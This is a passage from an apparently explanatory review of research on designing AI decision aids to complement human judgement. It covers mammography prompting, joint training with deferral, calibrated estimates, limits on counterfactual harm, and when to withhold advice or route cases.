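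Finally, the aid cannot prevent misses that occur despite a correct prompt. After the upgrade for difficult cancers, readers in the example would still miss 171 cancers in 1,000, including 117 easy ones that the aid had marked. Training that lowered readers' miss rate on easy cancers by 2 percentage points, whether or not the aid had marked them, would prevent 18 misses, as many as the tenfold improvement in the software.

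### Proposals from the mammography studies

Based on their studies of readers, Alberdi and colleagues (2005) suggested making the aid more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity and specificity did not improve. They thought an aid tuned to differ from its users might help them more than one tuned simply to be very good, but said the gain would depend on the algorithm and how much tuning it allowed.

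For example, a developer could accept more false prompts for masses and fewer for microcalcifications, which the aids already detect almost perfectly. Under the proposal, the developer chooses cases by how difficult readers find them. Difficulty is easier to measure than t(x), but it can mislead because readers often fail to identify some cancers even when a prompt is present, and extra sensitivity is wasted on those.

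They also raised the possibility of tuning the aid to each reader, automatically or by hand. This would suit readers whose weaknesses are stable and differ from one reader to another, but the data would accumulate slowly. A reader who sees 5,000 patients a year would see about 30 with cancer, and the service would not learn about some misses until much later. Test sets with known answers could supply the data faster, provided people read them as they read ordinary films.

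The proposal mentioned earlier, to remind readers of the aid's errors with made-up cases, is meant to lower w(x) without changing the aid. In the two-class example, reducing w on difficult cancers from 0.90 to 0.80 would prevent about 4 misses in 1,000. However, the reminders might also make readers trust correct prompts less. Correct prompts are much more common than missing ones, so a rise of only half a percentage point in r across all cancers would cancel the gain.

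Some suggestions concerned the display. The software could leave out prompts on features the reader had already marked, to reduce distraction, or explain on request why it had marked something. Alberdi and colleagues doubted whether developers could make such explanations reliable enough to avoid causing new problems. In the 2005 paper, they presented all of these suggestions as ideas to explore and reported no tests.

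### Training a model to complement people

Developers can account for the person's strengths when they train a machine-learning model. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) studies a system that decides for each case whether to answer by itself or consult a person. Its objective is the accuracy of the team's final answers, minus a penalty for each consultation.

Developers usually train the most accurate model they can, then decide when the system should consult a person. Wilder and colleagues trained the model and the rule for consulting together. When the system is likely to consult a person about a case, the model's own error on that case hardly affects the training score, so training mainly improves the model on the other cases. As in the ranking rule, the weight on each kind of error depends on how much the team relies on the machine.

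The method needs a set of cases, each with the correct answer and a person's answer. The researchers used volunteers' classifications of galaxies and pathologists' judgements of whether breast cancer had spread to lymph nodes. They measured how much the method reduced *loss* (errors plus a penalty for consultation) compared with training the two parts separately. The average reductions for one version of the method were as follows.

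| Task | Simplest model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 39% | 9% |
| Lymph nodes | 4.5% | 0–2% |

The gain was smaller for larger models, because training priorities matter less when a model can learn nearly everything. It was often larger when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, because it then mattered more which errors the model made.

The lymph node results show a clear case of errors moving to where they do less harm. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the images. The separately trained model failed on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model failed on none of it. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors in a group where the pathologists were almost always right. Aid B and Aid A in the opening example differ in the same way. But there were only 127 images, about 13 of them in the first group,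 and the overall loss fell by just 2%.

Wilder and colleagues used recorded answers from people who had never seen the model's output, instead of consulting people live. The results therefore show that a model can learn to fail on different cases than people do, but not how people would respond to such a model's advice.

### Is the most accurate aid the best teammate?

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered a person who sees a recommendation and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the problem costs λ points of effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, it pays to accept whenever the aid's confidence is at least

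a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person is perfectly accurate, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the confidence threshold is 75%. Above this threshold, the person fails exactly when the aid does, so t is 1. Below it, the aid's answer makes no difference, so t is 0. A developer should therefore accept lower accuracy on uncertain cases if this makes more of the confident recommendations correct.

Training for this objective needs only ordinary labelled data and assumed values of a, β and λ. Bansal and colleagues tested it on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained two kinds of model for this objective on each dataset and compared them with models trained for accuracy.

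The results support the argument only weakly. On the real datasets, the team's *expected utility*, which gives partial credit according to the model's confidence in the right answer, rose in six of eight comparisons. But the points a simulated team would have earned fell in all eight. In one credit dataset, the model learned to be uncertain about every case, so the person had to decide them all. The team then earned 0.50 points per case, compared with 0.575 when it used the more accurate model.

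Bansal and colleagues investigated whether the training had got stuck. They searched exhaustively through simple models with two inputs and found the same mismatch between the two measures. When they searched directly for the model that earned the most points, the gains on new cases from the real datasets were at most 0.007. They used examples from artificial data to show that the most accurate model is not always the best teammate. Their study had no human participants, and it did not show that their method finds a better teammate in practice.

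### Recommendations designed around compliance

The assumption that people accept every confident recommendation is unrealistic. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, instead describe each person's response by two quantities. A is the decision the person would make if the aid gave no recommendation, and C is 1 if the person would follow a recommendation and 0 if not. They assume that a recommendation never pushes someone towards the opposite decision. If R is the recommendation and Y the value of the outcome, the objective is to maximise

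E[Y(A)] + E[C × (Y(R) − Y(A))]

where the second term covers only the cases in which the aid gives a recommendation. Advice has value only if the person follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. An algorithm that gives excellent advice about decisions people already get right adds nothing.

Records of unaided decisions and their correct answers don't show when people will follow an algorithm's advice, so a developer who has only these records must make an assumption. If people are more willing to follow advice on the kinds of cases they decide badly, the developer should train the algorithm on their mistakes. A developer who can run an experiment can make fewer assumptions by giving people randomly chosen recommendations and measuring the outcomes.

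In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess had each participant make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and varied the algorithm at random between participants. Recommendations designed to complement people led to better decisions than those designed to be right as often as possible. The algorithm that helped most assumed that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm alone. This is direct evidence that designing for the user can work, although a simulated hiring task is very different from clinical work.

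A and C can both change with the algorithm. If an aid recommends hiring everyone, for example, a manager will soon stop taking its recommendations seriously. The same problem arises when t(x) shifts because the developer has changed the aid. Even a good experiment on one algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to a very different one.

### Measuring responses before choosing a design

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures people's accuracy with AI help, V(q), instead of modelling how they reason. V(q) is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing an AI system's estimate q that the answer is "true". The estimates must be *calibrated*, so that 70% of the statements given a 70% estimate are true. To maximise the share of correct classifications, the designer may automate some cases, delegate others to people, and choose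 how much of the estimate to show.

Suppose the system estimates that a statement is 95% likely to be true. Automatic classification will be right 95% of the time, so if people who see that estimate are right only 88% of the time, the system should decide. At an estimate of 60%, automatic classification is right 60% of the time, and a person who is right 75% of the time should decide. (These numbers are invented.)

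The researchers measured V in an online fact-checking experiment and used it to predict how five designs would perform. They then tested the designs in a second experiment, for which their registered plan specified 2,000 participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

The best design automated the cases where the AI system was confident and gave people the rest along with its estimates, but leaving out the estimates worked about equally well. People made too little use of confident estimates, and uncertain estimates added little to what they already knew. When people had to make every decision, showing them the estimates helped significantly, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact figure.

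V also lets a developer predict the value of a better AI system without another experiment on people. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

These predictions assume that people respond to a given estimate, such as 70%, in the same way whatever else the design does. The second experiment supports this assumption for five designs with the same AI system. The assumption is less certain for a new system, whose errors may be harder to spot, or for people who use a system for months.

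### Separate limits on harm and on failure to help

An average improvement can hide harm to people who were already right. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI system responds with its own set. The user can set separate limits on *counterfactual harm*, where the person's set contains the right answer but the system's omits it, and *complementarity error*, where both sets omit it.

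In a rough equivalent from the UK mammography trial, the aid missed the cancer in 14% of the readings where unaided readers found it and in 58% of those where they did not. The average failure rate of 25% does not show this difference. A developer who wanted to reduce the overlap between the aid's misses and the readers' misses could directly limit the aid's failure rate on the cancers that unaided readers miss.

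The original one-step version aims to keep the sets as small as possible while respecting both limits. Without this aim, a system could satisfy the limits by listing every answer, which is like covering a mammogram with prompts. For conversations with several steps, Noorani and colleagues use an algorithm with two thresholds, one for answers the person has proposed and one for all other answers. After each case, the algorithm loosens a threshold if the corresponding failure occurred and tightens it slightly if not.

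After T cases, the share with each kind of failure provably exceeds its limit by at most (1 + η) / (ηT), where η is the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1, this bound is 11 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.1 after 1,000. The proof makes no assumptions about how people behave or whether their behaviour changes. However, the method requires the right answer after every case, which a screening programme cannot provide.

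The limits are also expressed as shares of all cases. If people lack the right answer in 40% of cases, a system that never helps them still meets a 50% limit on complementarity errors.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 50 people, who estimated the number of shapes in a picture they saw for one second. Each did 20 trials with one of three versions of the system, chosen at random. People abandoned right answers more often when the limit on harm was 30% than when it was 5%, and recovered from wrong answers more often when the limit on complementarity errors was stricter. In one version, people who began with the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the system's set had omitted it at some point, and 5.1% of the time otherwise. The system did not omit answers at random, so part of that gap may be due to harder pictures. The experiment had no unaided group, so it shows that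 the limits influence people's decisions but not how much the system helps.

### Withholding advice or handing over the case

Sometimes the best improvement is to stop showing the aid's output for a class of cases. This helps if the aid fails on those cases more often than the break-even rate, as it narrowly did for difficult cancers under the unaided miss rates assumed earlier. Withholding the output for those cancers would prevent only about 0.5 misses in 1,000, compared with 18 for the tenfold improvement, but it would take almost no work.

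Withholding an aid's advice can be right even when the advice contains some useful information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who double-count the evidence they share with an AI system, as in Kong and colleagues' model. If the overlap in evidence is small, access to the system always helps. If the overlap is intermediate, a weak system does harm, and Amin and colleagues conclude that the designer should withhold its advice until the system is good enough to make up for the double-counting.

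Withholding some advice may also help. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, Noti and Chen found that it made people rely more on the advice they did get, and that a designer could use this to improve accuracy.

A more drastic alternative is to let either the person or the machine decide each case alone. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) use records of past decisions and their results to train a decision algorithm together with a router that assigns cases. Their method also allows for several people with different strengths. Assigning each case to one decision-maker avoids the need to combine two judgements, which people often do badly. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and assisted people. The assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

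*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theorem that a rule for combining a person and an AI system, such as a router, cannot in general outperform both if it uses only their overall accuracies. Routing therefore has the same problem as a developer's ranking of classes, and mixed classes can cause errors in both. In Shi and colleagues' study of AI safety questions, the available rules for choosing between two answers captured almost none of the possible gain.

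Handing over a case also removes a check. If the machine decides alone, all its failures become failures of the system, so t(x) is effectively 1 for those cases. If the person decides alone, the display must make clear that the aid has given no opinion. A mammogram with its prompts withheld would look exactly like one on which the aid had found nothing, and readers might take it as reassurance in cases where the developer had decided that the aid was not good enough to help.
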